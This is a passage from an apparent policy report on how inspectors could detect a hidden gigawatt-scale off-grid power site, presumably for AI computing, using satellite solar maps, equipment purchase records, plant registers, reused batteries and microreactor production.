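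| | Kruitwagen and colleagues | TransitionZero | Robinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel size | 10 m and 1.5 m | 10 m | 4.7 m |
| Latest images | September 2018 | March 2026 | June 2024 |
| Smallest solar site | 10 kW | 1 MW | 10,000 square meters |
| Solar sites found | 68,661 | over 108,000 | 86,410 |
| Wind turbines found | none sought | none sought | 375,197 |

All three rely on a segmentation model, a neural network that classifies each pixel of an image as solar panel or not. The model is trained on images of known plants, many of them outlined by volunteers on the free map OpenStreetMap. Some outlines follow the fence instead of the panels, or predate an expansion. Robinson and colleagues therefore dropped the examples that the model could not learn to reproduce, about 7% of 18,502. They also added more than 10,000 images without panels to train the model on what to ignore.

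The trained model searches images of the whole world and outlines each group of pixels it has marked. This has become cheap. Kruitwagen and colleagues needed about two months and 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time to process their images. Robinson and colleagues searched the world's land for both panels and turbines in 658 hours of chip time, which cost at most about $2,000, not counting the images. A small research group could repeat the search every quarter.

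Solar panels stand out partly because of how they reflect light that people cannot see. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which supplied the 10-meter images, record infrared as well as visible light. When Kruitwagen and colleagues removed or altered parts of the spectrum, they found that the invisible parts were important for telling whether a site had panels. They suggest that software might identify panels better than people can.

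The software still makes mistakes, such as marking other things as solar panels, so Kruitwagen and colleagues, like TransitionZero, have people check the results. Robinson and colleagues trained a second model on 300 outlines that people had labeled, and used it to remove false detections.

The software dates a plant by searching older images of the same place. Robinson and colleagues date a plant to the first quarter in which the model detects panels on at least a tenth of its final area, or 6 km² for a 60 km² plant. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper* instead gives a range, from the last image without the plant to the first showing it complete.

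### Accuracy, delays and misses

Precision is the share of a map's detections that are real solar plants, and recall is the share of real plants that the map finds. For sites above 10,000 square meters, Kruitwagen and colleagues reached a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 90% on plants they had outlined by hand. TransitionZero checked about 2,000 of its detections against sharper images and estimated that about 1% were false.

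Robinson and colleagues report much lower figures for solar, with a precision of 51% and a recall of only 20% when they counted whole installations. But their model found 80% of the panel area when they counted by pixel, so most of its failures must have been small sites or poorly drawn outlines. The pixel figure is therefore the better guide to whether the model would find a very large plant. For single wind turbines, precision was 91% and recall 82%. At that recall, the model would mark about 650 of the 800 turbines on a gigawatt site, far more than an analyst needs to notice a wind farm.

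A recall of 90% understates the chance of finding a gigawatt plant, because most test sites were far smaller. A 60 km² field is 6,000 times the 10,000 m² threshold. It fills about 600,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, and the model would have to fail on nearly all of those pixels to miss it.

Kruitwagen and colleagues left a more serious gap by searching only within 7 km of populated places, which excluded just over half of the world's land. The area they searched held 99.9% of the capacity in one of their sets of test plants. But they drew those plants from a database of known power plants, so the test shows little about an unannounced site far from any town. The two newer maps do not have this limit.

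Makers of public maps can also withhold details they know. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that keeps a worldwide register of power plants, blurs the locations of some solar projects in Ukraine. A government that watches solar sites with its own satellites would not depend on what others publish.

TransitionZero now plans to release each quarterly map about five weeks after the quarter ends, so a plant that first appears in early January reaches the public map about four months later. An analyst who already has a location can check it much sooner. Sentinel-2 passes over each place about every five days, according to *An Artificial Intelligence Dataset for Solar Energy Locations in India*, and its images are free. Places sunny enough for a solar plant also tend to have skies clear enough for usable images.

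Both delays are short compared with the time it takes to build the plant. TransitionZero's *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (2026) reports that a group of three Spanish solar plants totaling only 162 MW took 14 months to build. The Abu Dhabi plant will take at least as long, so several quarterly maps should appear while its panels are being installed.

Capacity estimates are less reliable than locations. TransitionZero infers a plant's capacity from its area and the usual spacing of panels in that country, and warns that the result will be wrong for a plant with unusually dense or sparse rows. Such estimates are also hard to check. For Spain, the map shows 46 GW and the official total is about 50 GW. TransitionZero attributes the gap to 9.3 GW of rooftop and other small systems that the map does not cover. But if the official total includes those systems, only about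 41 GW remains for the larger plants, which would mean the map overestimates their capacity.

TransitionZero's map holds 1,331 GW of solar capacity, while the world's total passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, according to *Global Market Outlook for Solar Power 2026-2030* (2026). Much of the difference is on rooftops. Systems below 1 MW make up about 42% of existing and planned capacity, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Global Solar Power Tracker*. If that share applies to installed capacity, the map includes about three quarters of the capacity in systems of 1 MW or more. The remaining gap is probably a mixture of sites just above 1 MW, plants too new for the latest images, and errors in estimated capacity, rather than very large plants.

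### Whether a plant this size would stand out

The average site on TransitionZero's map has a capacity of about 12 MW, so a 5.2 GW plant is more than 400 times as large. An analyst who sorted the map by size would find it near the top of the list in any country. It would also distort the national total in most countries. The map shows 17 GW in all of Africa, which one such plant would raise by almost a third, and 0.7 GW in Sweden, which it would raise more than eightfold.

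A sudden jump in mapped solar capacity would alert an analyst in most of the world, but not in China, India or Saudi Arabia, where the total is already growing quickly. China had 576 GW mapped in early 2026 and had added about 38 GW in three months, as much as seven plants of this size. India added about 10 GW in the same period. In Saudi Arabia, where very large projects are under way, the mapped total rose 22% in one quarter, according to TransitionZero's *Tracking the solar revolution* (2025).

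Plants of 3 to 5 GW or more are hard to count because the total depends on where one plant ends and the next begins. Global Energy Monitor lists solar farms by phase, meaning the panels built under one permit or contract, and a single site can have many phases with different owners. Several sites clearly pass 3 GW when their phases are added up. The Talatan park on the Tibetan Plateau in Qinghai covers hundreds of square kilometers and has more than 10 GW. The Midong plant in Xinjiang has about 3.5 GW, and Indian companies are building a solar and wind park at Khavda, near the border with Pakistan, that is due to reach 30 GW. There are probably no more than a few dozen such sites worldwide, most of them in the deserts and dry uplands of western and northern China.

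A small team of inspectors could examine every site on a list that short by hand, but most of the sites have an obvious and legitimate purpose. China has a national program to build hundreds of gigawatts of solar and wind "bases" in its deserts and send the electricity to eastern cities over long transmission lines. Global Energy Monitor puts the country's planned wind and large solar capacity at more than 1,500 GW. Robinson and colleagues show images of solar fields spreading quickly around the city of Ordos in Inner Mongolia between 2019 and 2023. An analyst would have no reason to find a new 5 GW field there odd.

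In a few places, a gigawatt site's turbines could also be mistaken for an ordinary large wind farm. The SunZia project in New Mexico has 916 turbines with a capacity of about 3.5 GW, close to what a gigawatt site would need, and Chinese wind bases are even larger.

Outside China, green hydrogen could be an innocent explanation for a giant solar field with no transmission line, because a plant that makes hydrogen with renewable electricity can run without a public grid. According to Global Energy Monitor, hydrogen projects are among the largest solar plants planned anywhere and account for more than half of the large solar capacity planned in Africa. Most of them are still only plans, however. A hydrogen plant also needs a water supply, electrolyzer halls and a way to ship its product, all of which would show in satellite images.

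An unusual location is a weak clue for a solar plant as large as 5 GW. In *Global Solar Siting from Geospatial Embeddings*, Rehman, Paletta and Song (2026) trained a model to recognize land that developers are likely to choose, using satellite data from two years before each plant appeared. An inspectorate could use such a model to flag solar plants on unlikely land, and it would work fairly well for ordinary plants. The fifth of the world's land that the model rates highest holds 84% of estimated solar generation. It holds only 67% of capacity, however, which Rehman and colleagues attribute to the atypical locations of the largest plants.

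Comparing satellite maps with written records is more promising. For projects above 20 MW, Global Energy Monitor compiles its register from government data, company reports and news, and tries to include every plant announced, begun or finished. A 60 km² solar field that appears on the map but not in the register would deserve a closer look straight away. However, the register comes out only once a year, and it is not fully independent of the satellite map because its makers worked on that map with TransitionZero. The comparison would also fail if a government announced the plant but misstated its purpose.

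Storage is probably the best way to narrow the list further. The Abu Dhabi plant will have 3.7 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of panels, enough for the plant to supply a gigawatt through the night. A desert base that feeds a large grid can use less storage because other power plants can supply the grid at night, and a site that powers electrolyzers can use less because they can slow down after sunset. Since February 2026, Global Energy Monitor's register has recorded which projects have storage or plan to add it, so an analyst can search for large plants with storage and then count the battery containers in sharp images.

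This clue will become less useful as batteries get cheaper. Kostantsa Rangelova of Ember, quoted in Modern Power Systems, expects people to ask how many batteries a large solar farm has, rather than whether it has any. For now, 5 GW solar fields with a full night's storage are rare enough that an analyst could investigate every one. The owner of the one in Abu Dhabi announced it before construction began.

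## Tracing the purchase of panels, batteries and turbines

A solar plant that can supply a constant gigawatt costs about $6 billion, and its developer starts ordering equipment before there is anything for a satellite to photograph. In Abu Dhabi, Masdar named its suppliers nine months before it broke ground. Purchase records can therefore warn an analyst earlier than images can, and they often name people who know more. But solar panels and batteries have become such ordinary goods that an order for an entire gigawatt site barely changes the world totals.

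### What a gigawatt plant has to buy

The quantities below are for a plant like the one in Abu Dhabi, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. The exception is the turbines, which are for a site running on wind alone. Most of the quantities are rough estimates based on typical equipment sizes.

| Purchase | Rough quantity | Where an analyst could find a record |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 9 million, in 13,000 shipping containers | supplier announcements, export statistics, ship manifests |
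| Inverters | 4 to 5 GW | supplier announcements, export statistics |
| Batteries | 2,700 to 3,800 container-sized units | supplier announcements, export statistics, dangerous-goods declarations |
| Transformers | about 1,000 small ones | manufacturers' order books |
| Mounting steel | 150,000 metric tons | port records, local steel suppliers |
| Wind turbines | 800 machines with 2,400 blades | manufacturers' order announcements, permits for oversize road loads |
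| Construction | several thousand workers at the peak | builders' stock exchange filings, job advertisements, work visas |
| Land | about 60 km² for solar | leases, land registries, planning and environmental permits |

Some of these records are nearly useless for tracing a site. Its steel is less than 0.01% of annual world production. All its panels would fill little more than one of the largest container ships, so ship tracking is unlikely to pick them out. Turbine blades are much easier to follow because they are so long that they travel as special cargo and often need a police escort on the road.

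Transformer purchases may be of limited use for tracing an off-grid site, even though large high-voltage models are scarce and buyers wait a long time for them. Small solar sites avoid that queue by using low-voltage transformers, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. A gigawatt site without a grid connection can avoid much of the queue because it never has to raise its output to the voltage of a long-distance transmission line. The off-grid design that Newkirk and colleagues modeled goes no higher than 34,500 volts, although a plant spread over 60 km² might use a higher voltage to move power across the site.

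An off-grid site also needs grid-forming inverters, which set the rhythm of the alternating current themselves instead of copying it from an existing grid. The site must also be able to restart without outside power, which engineers call a black start. An order for several gigawatts of such equipment does not prove that the buyer is building off-grid. The Abu Dhabi plant has both features, according to PV Tech's *Masdar breaks ground on ‘world’s largest’ 5.2GW/19GWh solar-plus-storage project* (2025), and it will feed a public grid.

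### The Abu Dhabi contracts

In January 2025, Masdar (2025) named Jinko Solar and JA Solar as its preferred suppliers of solar panels, at 2.6 GW each, and the Chinese battery maker CATL as its preferred supplier for all 19 GWh of storage. Masdar also named PowerChina and the Indian company Larsen & Toubro (L&T) as its preferred builders. CATL's shares rose by more than 5%, according to ESS News' *CATL to supply 19 GWh BESS for Masdar’s round-the-clock Abu Dhabi project*. When construction began that October, PV Tech still listed CATL as the supplier.

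CATL seems to have lost the battery order for Masdar's Abu Dhabi project. In May 2026, Sungrow (2026), a Chinese maker of inverters and batteries, announced that it would supply 7.5 GWh of storage and 2.6 GW of inverters. In July, the carmaker BYD's storage business won a contract for another 11.275 GWh, according to ESS News' *BYD to supply 11.275 GWh for Masdar’s Abu Dhabi RTC project* (2026). The two contracts total 18.8 GWh, which leaves almost nothing for CATL. JinkoSolar (2026) signed for 2 GW of panels instead of 2.6 GW, so JA Solar or another supplier has to provide the other 3.2 GW.

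Adding up the storage announced for CATL, Sungrow, BYD and PowerChina gives 45.5 GWh for a 19 GWh project. Part of the excess is double counting, because PowerChina's construction contract, signed in March 2026, includes 7.75 GWh of storage that the battery makers' figures already cover. "Preferred" suppliers should be listed as provisional until they sign, and a builder's figures should never be added to a manufacturer's.

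PowerChina is building the northern section, with 2.1 GW of panels, for nearly 14 billion yuan ($2 billion), according to Yicai's *PowerChina Jumps by Limit After Inking EPC Contract* (2026). Subtracting that section from the project's totals leaves 3.1 GW of panels and 11.25 GWh of batteries for the south, and the battery figure almost exactly matches BYD's order. BYD's batteries are therefore probably going to the south and Sungrow's to the north, though none of the companies announced this.

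Yicai also gave the location, Mshayrif. Two months later, Energy-Storage.News' *Masdar picks Sungrow as supplier for world’s largest 24/7 renewable energy project* still reported that only the emirate had been disclosed. An analyst reading only the English-language trade press would have missed the name. The analyst would also need to check it against images, because Masdar changed sites during planning.

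A battery order's ratio of energy to power is a better clue to its purpose than its size. According to Sungrow's press release, its batteries will charge for 8 hours and discharge for 16. Spread over 16 hours, 18.8 GWh comes to about 1.2 GW, enough to supply a gigawatt from late afternoon until the next morning with some to spare. ESS News lists BYD's station at 1,644 MW, so it could run at full output for almost seven hours, while many batteries built to serve a grid run for two to four.

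The contracts also help analysts estimate storage from the number of containers in satellite images. Sungrow will deliver its 7.5 GWh in a little over 1,000 units, or around 7 MWh each. An analyst who assumed the more common 5 MWh would underestimate the storage by about a third.

Executives have linked the project to the AI industry, but nobody has named the customer, and Norman (2026), in *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*, found no formal agreement to sell the power to anyone. So even for the best-publicized solar plant of its kind, the purchase records identify nearly every supplier but not who will use the electricity.

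### What would have come out without the publicity

Much of this is known because companies like to announce large orders. Otherwise, the first place to look would be stock exchange filings. Exchanges generally make a company disclose a contract that is large relative to its size, so very large companies may not have to disclose even big orders. A $2 billion contract is a small part of PowerChina's annual revenue, and BYD could probably take an 11 GWh battery order without filing a special notice. Such companies still have a commercial reason to announce orders. For example, PowerChina's shares rose 10% the day after its announcement.

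Filings also often leave out the buyer. In August 2026, L&T announced an order for three battery projects in the Middle East, totaling 6 GWh, for a client it called "notable." Angel One's *L&T Share Price in Focus; Wins Major Order for Three BESS Projects* (2026) points out that the company disclosed neither the client nor the locations. The description of the work still shows that these projects are not off-grid, because it includes substations and underground cables to connect the batteries to the grid. A similar order without any grid connection would deserve a closer look.

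Lenders are a better source of information than suppliers, when a project has lenders. Thirteen banks provided $5.1 billion of the $6.1 billion for the Abu Dhabi plant, according to Masdar (2026), and nine of them are based abroad. Their staff and lawyers would have wanted to know who would pay for the power. A government that paid cash would avoid that scrutiny, and it could probably afford to, because the plant costs roughly a tenth as much as a gigawatt data center with its chips.

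Customs data would still be available. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that China exported more than 350 GW of panels in 2025. China's customs service publishes monthly exports by product and destination, so shipments would still appear in its figures if the importing government stopped publishing its own. But these statistics show only that panels went to a country, so an analyst must still work out how many of them ordinary buyers installed.

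Imported panels are hard to trace to where they are installed, as Africa shows. The continent imported more than 18 GW of panels in 2025, while the research firm BloombergNEF counted only 9.2 GW of new solar south of the Sahara. Installations in North Africa explain some of the difference, but Jäger-Waldau thinks a considerable share of the imports went into small systems that nobody counted. It is therefore normal for a few gigawatts of panels to have no known destination. Tracing is harder still in the Emirates, because traders there re-export goods to the rest of the region.

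Without the announcements, an outsider would probably have seen a rise in Chinese exports to the Emirates and later a construction site in the desert. The suppliers' names, how the supply was divided between them and the 16-hour cycle would have stayed private.

### How large the orders are in their markets

The table compares each order with the market it comes from. The solar figures are from Jäger-Waldau, with China's installations converted from AC to DC using the paper's 1.4 ratio for China's targets. For batteries, the world totals come from Energy-Storage.News' *BloombergNEF forecasts 158GW of global energy storage deployments in 2026* (2026), the figures for China and the Middle East from Balkan Green Energy News' *Global energy storage installations surge 61.3% in 2025* (2026), and the US figures from SEIA's *U.S. Adds 58 GWh of New Energy Storage Capacity in 2025* (2026). The wind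 totals come from GWEC's *Global wind installations rise record 40%* (2026), the World Wind Energy Association's *WWEA Annual Report 2025* (2026) and, for the US, Eco-Business' *China leads global wind power installations* (2026).

| Order | Market | Market size | Order's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 GW of panels | World, 2025 | 697 GW | 0.7% |
| | China, 2025 | about 440 GW | 1.2% |
| 19 GWh of batteries | World, 2025 | 307 GWh | 6% |
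| | World, 2026 forecast | 459 GWh | 4% |
| | China, 2026 forecast | up to 203.5 GWh | 9% |
| | United States, 2025 | 57.6 GWh | 33% |
| | Middle East, 2025 | 8 GWh | 240% |
| 4 GW of turbines | World, 2025 | 165 GW | 2.4% |
| | World outside China, 2025 | 38.7 GW | 10% |
| | United States, 2025 | nearly 7 GW (onshore) | nearly 60% |

Panel purchases are the weakest evidence. The world's factories can make 1,635 GW of panels a year, more than twice the amount installed, so at full capacity they could fill a 5.2 GW order in little more than a day. Some of those production lines are old and uncompetitive, but there is enough spare capacity that an order of this size would not push up prices or delay other customers. The order would also be too small to show up as a gap in industry figures, because estimates of solar cell production in 2025 range from 850 to 900 GW, a spread almost ten times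 the size of the order.

Batteries have the same problem to a lesser degree. Estimates of the storage installed in 2025 range from 275 to 315 GWh, a gap about twice the 19 GWh that the Abu Dhabi plant needs. Balkan Green Energy News reports that manufacturers shipped 612 GWh of storage cells that year, more than double its figure for installations. Many of those cells must have been in warehouses, on ships or in unfinished projects, and 19 GWh could easily be among them.

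A regional total is much more informative. The Abu Dhabi order is more than twice what the whole Middle East installed in 2025, and an analyst watching Chinese battery exports to the region would find it hard to miss. Such orders are becoming less conspicuous as the regional market grows. The forecast for 2026 is 20.1 GWh, and BYD had already won a 12.5 GWh order for the Saudi grid. For panels, only 44 countries installed at least 1 GW in 2025. In any other country, 5.2 GW would be more than five years' normal demand.

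Turbines have the most concentrated supply of the three. Only 23 manufacturers installed turbines in 2025, and five Chinese companies accounted for 105 of the 178 GW reported in BalticWind.EU's *Record 178 GW of wind capacity installed in 2025* (2026), which counts turbines once they are standing. A panel maker may have no contact with the buyer after delivery, but a turbine maker usually studies the wind at the site, sends crews to supervise assembly and services the machines for years, so it knows exactly where they are. In a few weeks, an inspectorate could ask every manufacturer outside China where its turbines are.

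### A company, an importing state and China

A private company in an open economy is the easiest buyer to trace. In the United States, an order of this size would equal a third of the batteries or more than half of the onshore turbines installed in a year. Landowners would sign leases, which counties usually record, and the developer would need permits. Ship manifests in American customs data often name the sender and the receiver, although they leave out some importers. Importers of solar panels may have to document where the raw silicon came from, because of the ban on goods made with forced labor. The company would probably borrow money, and someone in its supply chain would almost certainly announce the deal.

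A state that imports its equipment can limit the records at home by giving itself the land, skipping the permits and paying in cash, but it controls very few of the records held by foreign factories, shipping lines and customs services. How much an observer learns therefore depends on the exporting country. China makes most of the world's panels and storage batteries, so it holds the best records of most states' imports. An inspectorate could compare factory deliveries with known projects if China cooperated, but would otherwise have only public export totals and whatever its intelligence services could add.

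Purchases are hardest to trace in China, which can make every item in the table at home, so buying them creates no customs record. China installed about 440 GW of panels and 130 GW of wind turbines in 2025, and the orders for a gigawatt site would be around 1% of the panel total and 3% of the turbine total. Chinese builders and manufacturers do publish contracts, as PowerChina did, but the disclosure rules let companies leave out state secrets. Subtracting exports and known installations from factory output would not reveal the orders either, because the estimates of output are too imprecise.

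For a Chinese site, purchase records for power equipment add little to what satellite images show. The same would hold for any country with a complete supply chain, but no other country has one on this scale. India and the United States make many panels but still depend on China for many of their battery cells. The data center's chips are more promising to trace because they cost several times as much as the power plant and come from far fewer factories.

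### Registers and the grid-connection test

The best-known official list of American power plants comes from Form EIA-860, an annual survey by the Energy Information Administration (EIA). An existing plant has to respond if its generators total at least 1 MW and if they, or the facility that houses them, are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A 5 GW off-grid solar field could therefore operate legally without appearing in the survey.

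The same test applies to form EIA-923, which collects data on how much electricity plants generate and how much fuel they burn. EIA also kept the test in the text it filed in 2026 to renew form 860.

The exemption leaves a gap in the records only for sites with no grid connection. A data center that makes all its own electricity but keeps a utility line for emergencies can draw power from the grid, so its plant has to respond to the survey. Developers of many of the gas-powered projects that Thomas counted expect a grid connection later, and those plants would enter the survey then.

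Air pollution rules have a similar gap. The federal Acid Rain Program makes large fossil-fuel power plants measure and report their emissions, but EPA (2026) concluded in July that the program does not apply to plants with no connection of any kind to the larger grid. This is because the program's definition of a generator relies on the 1990 edition of the same survey, form 860, which was for companies supplying electricity mainly to the public. The exemption matters more for gas plants than for solar ones, though an off-grid gas plant still needs an air permit. Since these two federal sources of data on power plants both leave out off-grid sites, a plant's absence from either is no evidence that it does not exist.

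Unofficial registers have no such condition. *G7 'falling behind' China* (Lempriere, 2026) reported in February that Global Energy Monitor listed about 4,900 GW of wind and large solar projects being planned or built. That list can include an off-grid project if it has left some public trace. The Abu Dhabi plant would make up about 0.1% of the total.

Comparing registers with images requires care because some countries list a solar plant by the DC rating of its panels and others by the AC rating of its inverters or grid connection. According to Jäger-Waldau, the DC rating can be up to twice the AC rating. A plant with 5.2 GWdc of panels could therefore be registered as 2.6 GW, and an analyst who missed the difference might conclude that half of the panels served a secret purpose.

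### Reused vehicle batteries

A site could get its batteries from old electric cars without ordering new ones. The largest example is in Sparks, Nevada, where the recycling company Redwood Materials has supplied a Crusoe data center with solar power and 63 MWh of reused battery packs since June 2025. Crusoe's chief executive said the project took about four months to get running, according to Fierce Network. Crusoe (2026) reports that the power system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which implies about 40 hours of outages.

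That is a good result, but the site is small and its battery is very large for the load. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* describes it as a 1 MW demonstration. The 63 MWh battery could run that load for more than two and a half days, compared with 19 hours in Abu Dhabi. Crusoe also uses the public grid as a backup to reach 99.9%, so the site is not strictly off-grid, and its generators should be in the survey according to the wording of Form 860.

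Crusoe now plans to expand from 4 container-sized data centers to 24, with a total of 20 MW, on the same power system. The existing solar array probably can't supply most of that power. It covers 20 acres, and even at twice the density of a typical American plant it would average only 3 or 4 MW. The battery can deliver at most 12 MW, and would last about five hours at that rate. Unless the companies add equipment, most of the electricity will have to come from the grid.

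The supply of used batteries would also limit a gigawatt site. Green (2025), in *Recycler Redwood builds 63MWh second-life EV battery microgrid for AI data centre*, reports that Redwood receives more than 20 GWh of batteries a year, about 90% of all the lithium-ion batteries and battery materials recycled in North America. Storage on the scale of Abu Dhabi's would take nearly all of that for a year, even if every pack were fit for reuse, and many are not. To avoid battery makers and customs records, a North American buyer would therefore have to depend on one recycler, whose staff would almost certainly notice.

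The packs would also be easier to see. In Nevada they cover about 10 acres and store 6.3 MWh per acre. At that density, 19 GWh would cover 12 km², at least twelve times the area of a yard of new battery containers.

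## What a gigawatt of microreactors would consist of

Microreactors run at night and under cloud, so a gigawatt site that used them would not need a battery to last until morning. It would fit on a few square kilometers, compared with 60 km² for a field of solar panels, and many of its reactors could arrive by truck. But it would need hundreds or thousands of reactors, and no American company had put one of this kind into commercial service by late 2026. The reactors would also give off about twice as much heat as the computers they powered.

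### From a chain reaction to electricity

In a reactor core, a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235. This releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The reactor is critical when this chain reaction sustains itself. A coolant carries the heat to a machine, usually a steam or gas turbine, that turns part of it into electricity, and the rest of the heat has to leave the site.

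Microreactors differ mainly in their coolant. Antares, a California startup, uses heat pipes, which New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* describes as steel tubes filled with sodium. The sodium boils at the hot end of each tube, and its vapor carries the heat to the other end, where it condenses and flows back without a pump. Each tube can carry a limited amount of heat, which favors small reactors.

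Valar Atomics, Radiant and Deployable Energy blow helium through the core instead. Helium cannot boil and stays chemically stable, so these reactors can run very hot. Aalo Atomics pumps liquid sodium through the core. Sodium carries far more heat than the same volume of gas, so a compact core can produce more power. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so designers usually put a second sodium loop between the core and the steam.

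The coolant can't be seen from outside the fence, but it affects what can be seen because it limits how large each unit can be and how much of its heat can become electricity. No heat engine can be more efficient than 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub>, where *T*<sub>h</sub> is the temperature of the heat source and *T*<sub>c</sub> that of the surroundings, both in kelvins. With surroundings at 40°C, the limit is 69% for helium at 750°C and 60% for sodium at 500°C. Real plants reach roughly half of these limits, so most of a reactor's heat goes to waste whatever the coolant.

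### Five critical reactors and ten kilowatts

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to bring three new reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. The department authorized the tests itself, so the developers did not need commercial licenses first. Four reactors met the deadline and a fifth followed in August.

Most of the tests were at zero power. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* defines this as a self-sustaining chain reaction with the core below its operating temperature and no fluid removing heat. The table covers the four reactors that should lead to power plants. Its figures come from *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a presentation by Garrish, the department's head of nuclear energy.

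| Reactor | Critical on | Heat in that test | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | June 4 | under 100 W | Mark-1, about 270 kW of electricity, in 2027 |
| Valar Ward 250 | June 18 | zero power | 100 kW of heat in July; higher-power tests in 2026–27 |
| Deployable Unity | June 30 | under 1 W | full power by July 2027 |
| Aalo-X | July 4 | under 10 W | full power, about 10 MW of electricity, in 2027 |

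Mark-0, Unity and Aalo-X together gave off less heat than a kettle, and Antares and Aalo ran their tests without sodium coolant in the reactor. The fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves in Texas, will inform the design of a reactor that makes isotopes for medicine and research, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), so it is not a step toward a power plant.

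Ward 250 is the only one of the five that has made electricity. At the start of July, Valar raised it to 100 kW and used it to run one Nvidia desktop computer. NEI Magazine gives the 100 kW as electrical output, but Valar's chief executive called it thermal energy in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage*. The figure must be thermal, because Garrish lists the reactor at only about 250 kW of heat. Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) gives the electrical output as around 10 kW, a hundred-thousandth of a gigawatt.

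Valar made that electricity with a thermoelectric generator, which turns a temperature difference directly into current. The generator has no moving parts but is very inefficient. At 10 kW of electricity per 100 kW of heat, a plant generating a gigawatt of electricity would discard 9 GW of heat. Valar needs a turbine for its planned 5 MW commercial unit, and NEI Magazine cites an assessment that adding one will be a significant engineering step.

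Other developers are at similar stages. Westinghouse's eVinci went critical at 663°C in tests that ended in September, but these too were at zero power, according to World Nuclear News' *eVinci sets temperature record during zero-power criticality tests* (2026). Radiant sent its 1 MW Kaleidos reactor to Idaho on a trailer in August (Radiant, 2026). It plans to deliver reactors to customers by 2028, according to its *Five Phase Testing Program Targets More Than 150 Hours at Full Power* (2026). Antares' Mark-1 was still under government review in late October, according to Patel's *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (2026).

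Data center developers are interested in microreactors but have committed to little. Aalo and the data center company Crusoe plan to pair a reactor with AI computing in Idaho in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). NANO Nuclear's agreements with data centers are non-binding, and the company may not fuel its first KRONOS reactor until 2029 or 2030 (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NANO Nuclear KRONOS*).

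Critics doubt that the summer's tests bring commercial power much closer. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by TechSpot, called the pilot program a "performative exercise" because it includes no money to build the reactors. Third Way, a center-left think tank, called the emphasis on the program "an unhelpful diversion" from federal loans of more than $17 billion for large reactors.

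Lyman's objection is weaker in Valar's case because the company has raised $1 billion from investors, but that would pay for only a small part of a gigawatt. The two large reactors recently completed in Georgia cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 GW. At the same price per kilowatt, a gigawatt of microreactors would cost at least $14 billion.

The tests show how quickly a company can build a small reactor. Aalo took eight months from groundbreaking to a chain reaction, its president said in a Department of Energy announcement (2026). Valar took nine months on an empty site in Utah. An analyst who expected a small reactor to take as long to build as a conventional nuclear plant would expect far more warning.

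### How many reactors, and who could make them

The number of reactors needed for a gigawatt depends on the design. The table uses Garrish's ratings for Antares, Radiant and Aalo, and NEI Magazine's for Valar.

| Design | Heat per unit | Electricity per unit | Units for 1 GW | Units with spares | Plant's waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-1 | 1 MW | 0.27 MW | 3,700 | 3,930 | 2.7 GW |
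| Radiant Kaleidos | 3.5 MW | 1 MW | 1,000 | 1,070 | 2.5 GW |
| Valar commercial unit | 12–15 MW | 5 MW | 200 | 220 | 1.4–2 GW |
| Aalo-X | 30 MW | 10 MW | 100 | 110 | 2 GW |

The number of spares is an estimate based on the assumptions that each reactor is available 95% of the time, that outages are independent, and that the site needs its full gigawatt 99% of the time. Smaller reactors need proportionally fewer spares because outages average out across more units. But a flaw in a shared design could stop every reactor at once, including the spares.

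A site could need more units to allow for refueling. According to *A fission reactor the size of a 20-foot shipping container went critical* (Reyes, 2026), Unity will need a new core every five years. At that interval, a site with 1,000 reactors of 1 MW would change about four cores a week. Used fuel also has to cool before anyone can move it. Even Mark-0, which will produce less than 100 W, will sit for 30 to 180 days before workers remove its fuel, according to POWER Magazine.

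If each 1 MW reactor had to stand idle for 180 days after five years of operation, the site would need about 1,100 units instead of 1,000 for that reason alone. If the operator replaced each used reactor immediately, about 100 used ones would still be cooling on the site at any time.

No factory yet makes microreactors in anything like the numbers a gigawatt site would need. Valar's goal is to produce several a week. At three a week, it could make 220 units, enough for a gigawatt site, in about 17 months. Its first planned AI site, in Utah with Nvidia, would use only six reactors, or 30 MW. Aalo plans its first commercial group of reactors for 2028 and more than a gigawatt by the end of 2030, which would take at least 100 units. Radiant has announced a factory in Tennessee that would eventually build 50 reactors a year. At that rate, equipping a gigawatt site would take more than 21 years.

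Antares is fitting out more than 320,000 square feet of factory space in California. It would have to finish 25 Mark-1 units a week to supply 3,930 in three years. James Richards of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance told reporters that moving from these tests to large-scale production was "not a given".

For some years, a gigawatt site would take most or all of one manufacturer's output, and other customers waiting for reactors would probably notice. Enough solar panels to power the same site would take less than 1% of a year's world market. Fuel supply also limits reactor production, because several designs use HALEU, which is scarce.

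### Three gigawatts of heat

At one-third efficiency, reactors that deliver 1 GW of electricity produce 3 GW of heat and discard 2 GW of it. The computers turn the 1 GW of electricity back into heat, so the site gives off 3 GW in total, compared with 2 GW for a gas-powered site and little more than 1 GW for a solar one.

An operator can use some of the reactors' heat to cool the computers. *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) discusses absorption chillers, which use heat instead of electricity to produce cooling. A site that used them would need somewhat less electricity and so fewer reactors, but the heat that drove the chillers would still leave through the cooling equipment.

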